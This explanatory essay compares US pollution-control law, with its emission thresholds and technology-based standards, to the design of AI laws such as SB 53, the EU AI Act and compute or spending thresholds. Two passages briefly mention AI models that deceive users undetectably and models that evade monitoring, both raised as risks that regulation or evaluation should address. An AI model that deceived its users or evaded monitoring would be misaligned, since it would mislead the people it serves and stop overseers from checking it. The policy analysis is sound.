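# Lessons from pollution control for regulating AI models and their uses

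## What pollution law and AI law each regulate

Pollution law limits the harm from what factories, power plants, vehicles and other sources release into air and water. AI law is a smaller body of rules that binds the companies that train AI models, the businesses that use them, or both. Legislators in either field have to decide whom a rule covers, how much it demands, and at what point between the source of a harm and the person who suffers it the rule applies. The United States has made such decisions about pollution since the early 1970s, while the main statutes on AI date from 2024 or later.

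Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and substantially amended it in 1977 and 1990. Under the Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national targets for air quality, which the states must meet through their own plans. The EPA also limits what new industrial plants and new motor vehicles may emit. Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, credit it with large falls in pollution by 2015, including 99 percent for lead in the air and 84 percent for sulphur dioxide, though only 32 percent for ozone. The Clean Water Act of 1972 covers rivers, lakes and coastal waters. Anyone who discharges a pollutant into them from a pipe, ditch or similar outlet needs a permit, which sets limits on the discharge.

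The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, contains rules on both uses and models. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a catalogue of legal definitions of AI, describes the Act's framework as sorting AI systems by risk and intended purpose. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Act also has a separate category for the most advanced models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

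Three American states have laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (also known as SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three very similar in scope and substance. Each requires large developers to adopt a written framework for managing severe risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only Illinois also requires them to pay for an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers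 take effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### A pollutant's path from plant to person

Mercury is a useful example because it starts as an air pollutant, covered by one statute, and becomes a water pollutant, covered by another. Coal contains traces of mercury, and power plants release it through their stacks when they burn the coal. Coal plants produce nearly half of US mercury emissions (van Deelen, *EPA Loosens Rules Allowing Coal Plants to Release More Mercury*, 2026). The mercury settles on lakes and rivers, or settles on land and washes into them. Bacteria in the sediment then convert it into methylmercury, which the Congressional Research Service's *Mercury in the Environment* describes as a more toxic form that can accumulate in fish. People who eat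 enough of the fish risk damage to the nervous system, and children risk delays in their development.

Mercury can travel a long way from its source. Researchers found high levels in the White River well downstream of Indianapolis, so people fishing in open country still ran a significant risk, they write in The Conversation's *How poisonous mercury gets from coal-fired power plants into the fish*.

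A rule can apply at several points along this path. The most obvious is the smokestack. EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2011 required coal plants to cut their emissions sharply, which operators could do by fitting filters or converting to another source of energy. The standards cut mercury emissions by an estimated 90 percent, according to Down To Earth's *How poisonous mercury can get from coal-fired power plants into fish*. In February 2026, EPA repealed a later tightening of the standards and returned to the earlier limits. A rule can also set a target for the mercury in the river's water or fish, and regulators can then work back to whoever put it there. Officials can also address the people who eat the fish. Under health advisories in Indianapolis, pregnant women should avoid some of the river's fish entirely. This protects those who hear the advice but doesn't remove mercury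 from the river.

Rules nearer to the harm can miss its main sources, as they do with mercury. States have listed thousands of water bodies as impaired by mercury, but EPA's *Impaired Waters and Mercury* explains that pipes usually discharge very little of it into these waters compared with what falls from the air, some of which comes from other countries. A state could tighten every discharge permit on such a river and hardly reduce the mercury in its fish. To find out which sources mattered, EPA had to model mercury falling from the air across the lower 48 states and trace the contributions of roughly 300 of the largest emitters.

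### An AI model's path from training to harm

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the corresponding path for AI into seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, platforms that support or distribute those applications, and end users.

Suppose a developer trains a language model, a software firm builds it into a recruiting tool, and an employer uses the tool to rank applicants. The tool ranks a qualified woman lower because of a pattern in old hiring records. The law could regulate the chips, as export controls do; the model, as the three frontier laws do; or the hiring decision. Illinois has now legislated on both the model and this use of it, because it has a separate statute on discriminatory AI in employment, which imposes different duties.

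Not every AI harm passes through all the stages. Somebody who uses a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack may not need an application built on that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that training could give a model a tendency to deceive that its users would have little ability to detect.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest, as a rule of thumb, that rules are blunter the further upstream they apply. A rule on models affects every later use, good and bad, while a rule on applications can target just the bad ones but requires monitoring a great many applications. Pollution law faces a similar trade-off between regulating at the smokestack and at the river. But mercury in fish benefits nobody, so a plant that captures it gives up only money. The ability that lets a model write a fraudulent email also lets it write an honest advertisement,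 so a developer that removes the ability prevents both.

### Four kinds of standard

Pollution lawyers sort limits with four terms, which overlap in ways that can mislead a newcomer.

A *technology-based standard* sets a limit at the level that a known control method or the best-performing plants achieve. The Clean Water Act's effluent guidelines, which are national limits on industrial wastewater, work this way. EPA studies an industry, identifies the best technology that the industry can afford, and sets the limit at what that technology achieves. EPA does not consider the condition of the particular river at this stage. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* says that a factory need not install that technology if it meets the limit.

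A *performance standard* sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the means, while a *design standard* prescribes the equipment or method. Congress made performance standards the default in the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, the section of the Clean Air Act on new industrial plants. EPA may not require a plant to install a particular control system to meet such a standard. It may prescribe equipment or working practices only when a performance standard is not feasible, either because the pollutant cannot pass through a stack or similar outlet or because measuring it is impracticable. EPA must return to a performance standard once one becomes feasible.

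Regulators in most places quite rarely explicitly require the use of a named device, according to *Technology Specifications*, a guide from Alberta Environment, the Canadian province's regulator. But an emissions limit can have the same effect in practice if only one product on the market can meet it. The guide gives Alberta's own rules on sulphur recovery as a possible example.

An *ambient standard* is a target for the air or water itself. For sulphur dioxide, EPA has set it at 75 parts per billion, measured over the worst hours of the year and averaged over three years. No single plant can violate this standard, because it applies to the air rather than to any one plant's emissions, so a regulator has to translate it into limits on individual polluters. EPA's *Permit Limits-TBELs and WQBELs* describes how a state works out the total load of a pollutant that a polluted river can take and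 still meet its target, then divides that load among the sources. According to *Environmental Regulations and Approvals*, a legal text, regulators can identify violators far more easily under emission limits than under targets for environmental quality.

The four terms describe two separate choices. A regulator can derive a limit from what controls can achieve or from what the surroundings can tolerate, and can express it in a rule by requiring a particular means or a particular result. Any combination is possible.

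| | The rule states a result | The rule states a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Derived from what controls can do** | No plant of this type may emit more than good equipment allows | Every plant of this type must install a scrubber |
| **Derived from what the surroundings can bear** | This plant may discharge only its share of what the river can take | Plants must install a scrubber where the local air is too dirty |

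A technology-based standard is often a performance standard as well. Under the Clean Air Act, a "standard of performance" for a new plant reflects the reduction achievable with the "best system of emission reduction" that EPA finds adequately demonstrated. EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* says the agency generally sets levels of performance and does not mandate a technology. But usage varies. Alberta's regulator calls rules based on the best available technology "design-based standards", even though firms there can choose an equivalent alternative.

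The American frontier laws fit none of the four terms well. They set no numeric limit on the risk a model may pose, and they name no safeguard that every developer must install. They are closer to *management-based regulation*, in which a firm must write, follow and revise its own plan for controlling risk. One likely reason is the difficulty of measurement. A numeric limit on wastewater is enforceable only if there is an approved test for the pollutant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe great uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties in AI models. When an emission cannot be measured, the Clean Air Act has EPA regulate what the firm does instead, and AI legislators are arguably in the same position for now.

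### Triggers, duties and two different debates

A *trigger* is the test that determines whether a rule covers a firm, plant or model. The *duty* is what the rule then requires. People who compare pollution law with AI law easily confuse triggers and duties, since both are often numbers.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Clean Air Act class a plant as a "major" source if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons or more of any air pollutant a year. A plant that emits 150 tons must meet requirements that smaller plants do not, but emitting that much does not in itself break the law. Other parts of the Act limit its emissions.

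A *compute threshold* works in the same way. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, with 10^26 as a common figure in American proposals, and uses the count as a stand-in for how capable the model is. A developer may lawfully train a model above the threshold, but certain duties then apply. Changing the figure changes who has those duties but not how strict they are, so a "tougher threshold" in the news may mean only that more companies have to publish a safety plan. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds as hardware and algorithms improve, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

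This distinction is the main reason for caution about the comparison. Disputes over pollution are mostly about how strict a limit should be, and hardly anyone on either side doubts that the polluting plant is the thing to regulate. Morag-Levine (2024), in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards*, gives the example of ethanol plants, which release vapours that contribute to smog. A uniform rule requires every such plant to use the available controls, while a locally tailored rule exempts plants in areas with fairly clean air. In 1872 Britain's chief inspector of alkali works was already asking why a manufacturer in an empty district should face the same law as one in a crowded street. In the United States, critics have also called technology-based standards wasteful where the cost exceeds the benefit, a charge that the Center for Progressive Reform, which defends such standards,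 sets out and disputes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses as central to the debate, but they reject both as the main basis for frontier AI law. They favour *entity-based regulation*, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. They leave open how heavy the resulting duties should be. That question is separate from what to regulate, since a law could place light duties on models and very heavy ones on uses, or the reverse.

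A finding that strict uniform limits cleaned up a river is evidence about strictness, but a legislator cannot tell from it whether to regulate the company that trained a model or the employer who bought it. To decide that, the legislator needs an account of which part of pollution law corresponds to which part of AI law.

### Two candidate pairings

One account compares *model-based regulation*, whose duties attach to a model or its developer before any particular use, to technology-based standards in pollution law, because both apply at the source. A paper mill has to meet the national limit on its wastewater whether it stands on a large clean river or a small dirty one, and a frontier developer has to write its safety framework whoever its customers are. The account compares *use-based regulation*, whose duties attach to applications such as hiring or credit scoring, to ambient standards,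 because both begin where the harm occurs and vary with the setting.

The other account compares AI regulation to car regulation. A manufacturer must certify that a type of car meets emission standards before selling it, and other rules govern how owners maintain and drive the cars afterwards. On this view, a rule on AI models resembles certification because it applies to one maker before the product reaches millions of users. A rule on uses resembles the rules on maintenance and driving because it applies to whoever is using the product.

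The analogy to technology-based and ambient standards concerns what determines a rule's limit, while the analogy to cars concerns when in a product's life a rule applies. An AI law could therefore fit one analogy well and the other badly.

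## Who is covered: size thresholds for polluters and for AI models

Covering a firm costs the firm money and takes up the regulator's time, so legislators in both fields leave small firms out. The Clean Air Act measures size in tons of pollution a year. The frontier AI laws measure it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the American ones add the developer's revenue. Most of the trouble with AI thresholds arises because compute matters only as a stand-in for capability, whereas a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide does harm directly.

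### Tons per year

The Clean Air Act has several thresholds for a "major" source, including the 100-ton one. For toxic pollutants such as benzene, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one substance or 25 tons of several combined. For smog-forming vapours in places with bad smog, Congress lowered the threshold, to as little as 10 tons in the worst places. For permits to build a new plant where the air is fairly clean, the threshold is 250 tons, or 100 tons for 28 listed kinds of plant, including oil refineries and steel mills.

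These figures refer to what a plant could emit if it ran all year at full capacity, or at the highest level allowed by any binding limit on its hours or output. An owner can therefore tell from the design, before construction starts, whether the plant will be major.

An owner whose plant crosses the threshold for operating permits must obtain a permit that lists all the plant's pollution limits in one document, pay fees, and certify each year whether the plant complied. Crossing the threshold for construction permits brings heavier requirements. Before building anything, the owner must model the plant's effect on local air and commit to the best available controls.

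### Carbon dioxide and the 100-ton line

Congress wrote these figures in 1977 and 1990 with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot in mind. In 2007 the Supreme Court held, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act's general definition, and in 2010 EPA set greenhouse-gas limits for new cars. The permit provisions refer to "any air pollutant". EPA took this to mean that once it regulated a pollutant under any part of the Act, the permit requirements automatically applied to that pollutant.

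A hundred tons is a lot of sulphur dioxide, but so little carbon dioxide that the boilers in large office buildings, apartment blocks and hotels can emit that much. EPA estimated that applying the permit thresholds to greenhouse gases would increase applications for construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The number of sources that needed operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the annual cost of running that programme from $62 million to $21 billion.

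EPA thought Congress could not have intended this, so it raised the thresholds. Under its 2010 "Tailoring Rule", greenhouse gases would trigger the permit requirements only at 75,000 or 100,000 tons a year, depending on the type of project. EPA said it would consider smaller sources later.

The Supreme Court rejected the central part of the rule in June 2014, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that EPA could not require a permit from a plant solely because of its greenhouse gases. The Act did not require EPA to count those gases towards the permit thresholds, he reasoned, since EPA had long read "any air pollutant" more narrowly in that part of the Act. He also found it unreasonable to read the Act in a way that was workable only if EPA multiplied the statute's figures several hundred times. The figures of 100 and 250 were unambiguous,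 and an agency could not rewrite them to suit its policy.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, agreed that applying the figures literally to carbon dioxide made no sense. He would have let EPA read an unwritten exception into the statute for sources too small to be worth regulating. The majority and the dissent therefore disagreed more about who had the power to fix the problem than about what a sensible result would be.

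The Court separately voted seven to two to let EPA require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that needed a construction permit anyway because of their other pollutants. These plants produced about 83 percent of the greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, and the plants EPA could no longer cover would have added only about 3 percent. EPA lost the legal argument but was lucky to keep nearly all the coverage, because the biggest emitters of carbon dioxide were also big emitters of other pollutants.

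### Operations and revenue

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The developer can argue that an unusual model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use the model. The Commission amends the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

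California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold for models and adds a second threshold for companies. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is any person that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

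New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures, and Illinois's act takes the same approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

An early version of California's bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a later Assembly analysis. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's Department of Technology must instead send the Legislature recommendations on the definitions every year, with the first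 report due by January 1, 2027.

The European Commission thus has the power that EPA tried to exercise in 2010. California's Department of Technology doesn't, so the Legislature will have to pass a new law if 10^26 turns out to be a bad figure. The legislatures of New York and Illinois can also amend their figures, and the three states don't have to coordinate their changes.

### Counting the operations

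Engineers estimate the compute used to train a language model with a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

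Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to pass the Californian threshold with a model of the same size.

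One can also estimate the computation used to train a model from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips running at that speed for a year. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this calculation from its own records, so a regulator need not rely entirely on the developer's word.

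Deciding which operations to include is harder. The approximation covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. California's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes the computing used to generate artificial training data.

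Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the compute used in pretraining. They considered post-training too small to matter, since it usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. They also argued that measuring it was impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and other firms then fine-tune it again. The measurement problem remains, but their argument about size has become much weaker. The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches models to work through problems at length, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

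Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a legal definition would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count twice. A model might also keep learning after release, and its total would then rise for as long as anyone used it. States could settle these cases differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in its neighbour, even though both set the threshold at 10^26.

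### How the threshold drifts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A new model with that capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below Europe's after about 15 months.

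The same arithmetic shows that a fixed compute threshold loosens over time. After two years, a model trained with 10^26 operations is as capable as one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 at the start. If the legislature left the threshold unchanged, the capability at which a model is covered would rise 36-fold, measured by the operations originally needed to match it. A threshold set in tons of sulphur dioxide doesn't loosen this way, because a ton damages lungs as much now as it did in 1977.

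Growth in training compute has the opposite effect, bringing more models over a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so the biggest new models tend to pass thresholds that legislators set a few years before. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, worried that its 10^26 threshold would come to cover many ordinary models as computing became cheaper. The bill's drafters responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models with worrying abilities while covering inefficient ones without them.

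Officials could account for more efficient pretraining by revising the compute threshold every year or so, but Epoch AI argues that this probably won't be enough, because developers now gain capability in ways that have little to do with total training compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though o1 also spent longer on each answer.

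Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a large one. In an early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's performance with 3 percent of the computing. Regulators who count only the computing used to train the small model leave out most of the computing that contributed to its performance.

### Claude models under California's definitions

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of the models below 10^26 set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, as California's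 definition does.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations is not a frontier model under California law, so Anthropic does not have to publish the transparency report that the law requires when a developer releases a frontier model.

The company's own status depends on a different test. Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. The definition has no time limit, so old models still count. Kaplan's "most" allows for such a model, and one commenter under backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, exceeded 10^26. If any model did, Anthropic would also be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million.

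But SB 53 can cover a developer without covering all its models. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 operations isn't one. A developer could therefore be subject to the law but have few duties for the models most of its customers use. A rival that built equally capable models without crossing the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The gap is smaller in Europe, where models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are still presumptively covered.

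The second holding in the greenhouse-gas case suggests a solution. A plant that needs a construction permit because of its sulphur dioxide must also control its carbon dioxide, even if the carbon dioxide alone would not have triggered the permit requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar design for AI, in which training one model above 10^26 brings a developer under the law and its duties then cover its risky activities generally. California could close much of the gap by widening what a covered company must do, without changing its threshold. The law would still not cover a competitor that had never trained a model above the threshold.

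### Measured capability

Legislators could base coverage on what a model can do. For example, a law might cover any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, however little compute was used to train it. Such a law would keep covering the same capabilities as algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is a better guide to risk than compute.

They object that capability can be measured only after training, and that measuring it costs too much. A developer can estimate compute from its plans before training, much as the owner of a proposed plant can estimate how many tons it will emit. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.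 A capability threshold currently does badly on all three criteria.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This would be especially damaging while the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. The Clean Air Act partly avoids the problem because officials can calculate from a plant's design how much it could emit, even if the owner never checks. A capability trigger would probably require outsiders to test the models of at least every developer above some size, which would make size the real trigger.

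### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to pace their work. Each would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure as a threshold for regulation.

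A threshold based on loss is attractive because loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute doesn't change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. An official who looked only at the number of training operations could miss much of a change like that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a good candidate for one measure among several.

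Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A central drawback is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Kaplan's evidence, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different text and ran the capability tests in different configurations, though the Sonnet figures all come from one company.

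Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make models harder to align with what people want. A trigger that only brought reporting duties would give developers less reason to change how they train than a limit would. Differences in datasets would be a serious problem for either rule. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, but a legal threshold would need one agreed body of text that every developer used for the test and none used for training.

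Anthropic's alternative would assess what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does. Independent evaluators with access to the company's internal processes would take part. This gives a fuller picture of risk than any single number, but it takes a lot of work, and someone must first decide which companies to examine.

### The company's spending

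Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for an entity-based trigger defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan model their approach on bank regulation because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A company's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might let a rival government steal a dangerous training method, or use an untrustworthy model to build the next one. Neither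 risk depends on how many computing operations went into a particular product.

A spending trigger also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define "new". A company covered because of its spending could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

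A spending threshold can fully cover a company that SB 53's revenue threshold does not. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion of it on training in a year, and sells almost nothing. Under SB 53, it would have only the lighter duties, and only if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover it in full because of its spending.

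Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by looking at who controls the group. They are more troubled by the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models, because the threshold would then miss the companies that build them. They concede that they have no very good answer for those companies.

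The sixfold estimate makes that objection pressing. At constant chip prices, the result of a $500 million training run could be reproduced two years later for about $14 million. Spending is a good way to identify companies that may produce something new, but it is poor at identifying those that reproduce what was new two years ago. Compute has the same weakness, so the objection is no reason to prefer it.

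### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of the criticism of compute and accept that it is a crude proxy for risk, but they argue that critics expect too much of it. They think a compute threshold should identify the models that deserve a closer look. The developer would then notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. To choose models for a closer look, a regulator wants a number that is cheap to obtain, available before training, and open to checking by outsiders. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, because using less compute usually makes a model less capable, and that small companies rarely reach it, because computing is expensive.

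Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm leads only to a notification and some tests. It is a much weaker answer to Kaplan's figures, because a first filter fails when it misses the models that most need examining, and those models then never get tested. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute, which suggests that the method can still work if the threshold is lowered. Europe's threshold of 10^25 probably still works as a filter, but California's, at 10^26, already looks too high.

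Lowering the threshold is practical only if the first duties are light. EPA got into difficulty in 2010 because crossing 100 tons meant that even a building with a large boiler needed a full permit, with all its paperwork and fees. If crossing the threshold had required only a one-page registration, several million more registrations would have been a nuisance but manageable. An AI law could require a short notification at 10^25 FLOP or below and reserve audits for developers that spend heavily or whose models do worryingly well in tests.

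California may go further and set baseline standards for all AI companies, under recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature agrees, a company's size will matter much less in determining whether it is covered, and the cost to a ten-person company will depend on what the standards require.

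## Limits based on what good practice achieves

Officials who write a technology-based standard decide how much a regulated firm must do based on what the better plants already achieve, so they don't need to know exactly how much harm the pollution causes. That makes the approach attractive for AI, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely a given model is to contribute to a disaster.

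### From a survey of plants to a number in a permit

EPA has written technology-based limits on wastewater for 59 industries. It divides these industries into more than 450 subcategories, including one for apple juice, because a limit that one kind of factory meets easily may be impossible for another.

For each industry, EPA collects information on how plants operate, what their wastewater contains, which treatments they use and what they can afford. It then chooses a reference technology. EPA's *Technology-Based Effluent Limitations for Non-POTWs* (2021), a training course for the officials who write permits, calls this the "model technology". EPA uses that technology to derive a national limit, usually an amount of pollutant per unit of production.

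The course works through the limits for an apple juice factory. One of them is for biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen bacteria will use up as they break down the waste, leaving less for fish. The national rule allows 0.30 pounds for every 1,000 pounds of raw material. A factory that processes 200,000 pounds of apples a day therefore has a limit of

(200,000 ÷ 1,000) × 0.30 = 60 pounds a day

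as a monthly average. For suspended solids the allowance is 0.40 pounds, which gives 80 pounds a day. A factory twice the size could discharge twice as much. The rule limits how dirty the production of apple juice may be, but it doesn't cap the total that reaches the river.

The national limit binds a factory that discharges into a river only once an official writes it into the factory's permit. If the official mistakenly makes the permit too generous, a factory that obeys it still complies with the Act. Where no national limit exists, the official uses what EPA calls "best professional judgment", following much the same steps EPA uses to set a national limit, but for a single plant and often starting from the permit of a similar one.

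Congress expected EPA to tighten the limits as treatment improved, but EPA last revised the rule for canned fruit and vegetables, which covers apple juice, in 1976. Limits for almost two thirds of the regulated industries are 30 to 50 years old, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2024), a campaign group. GAO's *EPA's Effluent Guidelines Program*, a 2012 report by Congress's auditors, suggests one reason. EPA screened industries for possible new limits mainly by how hazardous their discharges were, so it may have overlooked industries where better treatment had become available.

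### Best practicable, best available, maximum achievable

The Clean Water Act of 1972 gave existing factories until 1977 to match the "best practicable" technology and until 1983 to match the "best available". EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* defines best practicable performance as the average of the best existing performance by well-run plants, and best available performance as the very best that plants have achieved or could achieve. EPA weighs the total cost of a best practicable limit against the pollution it removes. For a best available limit, EPA considers cost mainly to decide whether the industry can afford it.

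If every plant in an industry performs badly, the average of the best ones is a poor standard. EPA can then set a best practicable limit stricter than any plant currently meets, as long as plants could practically adopt the technology needed to meet it.

The Clean Air Act also bases limits on what good practice achieves. All new plants must meet a standard based on the best "adequately demonstrated" system for cutting emissions. The owner of a large new plant in an area with fairly clean air must also use the "best available control technology", which officials determine separately for each plant. Under the U.S. Code, the resulting limit must be at least as strict as the national standards. For toxic air pollutants, Congress required the "maximum degree of reduction" that EPA finds achievable.

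| Standard | Applies to | How officials find the level |
|---|---|---|
| Best practicable technology (water) | Existing plants | Average of the best plants, with cost weighed against the pollution removed |
| Best available technology (water) | Existing plants, for toxic and other non-conventional pollutants | Best performance the industry can afford |
| New-source standard (water) | New plants | Best demonstrated technology, usually the strictest of the water standards |
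| New-source standard (air) | New and modified plants | Best "adequately demonstrated" system, considering cost |
| Best available control technology (air) | Large new or modified plants where the air is fairly clean | Case by case, at least as strict as the national standards |
| Maximum achievable control technology (air) | Sources of toxic air pollutants | At least as strict as the average of the best existing plants |

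New plants usually face stricter rules because their owners can include pollution controls in the design from the start, while owners of old plants have to fit them around existing equipment.

### The floor for toxic air pollutants

Congress left EPA unusually little discretion over toxic air pollutants. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. Lawyers call this minimum the floor.

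Suppose an industry has 50 plants. Twelve percent of 50 is six, and the six cleanest plants emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant. The floor is

(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) ÷ 6 = 24 ÷ 6 = 4 units

Only four plants already meet this limit. The plants that emit 5 and 7 units are among the best in the industry, and they still have to improve, along with the 44 dirtier ones.

EPA is not allowed to relax the floor because of cost. It then considers whether plants could achieve a stricter limit, such as 3 units, taking cost and energy use into account. A new plant must do at least as well as the best similar plant, so its limit could be no higher than 2 units. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, EPA sets the floor by averaging the best five. With the five lowest figures above, the floor would be 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4 units.

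EPA ranks the plants partly from questionnaires (EPA 2015). It averages only plants whose emissions it has information about, so a very clean plant that it never surveys does not tighten the limit.

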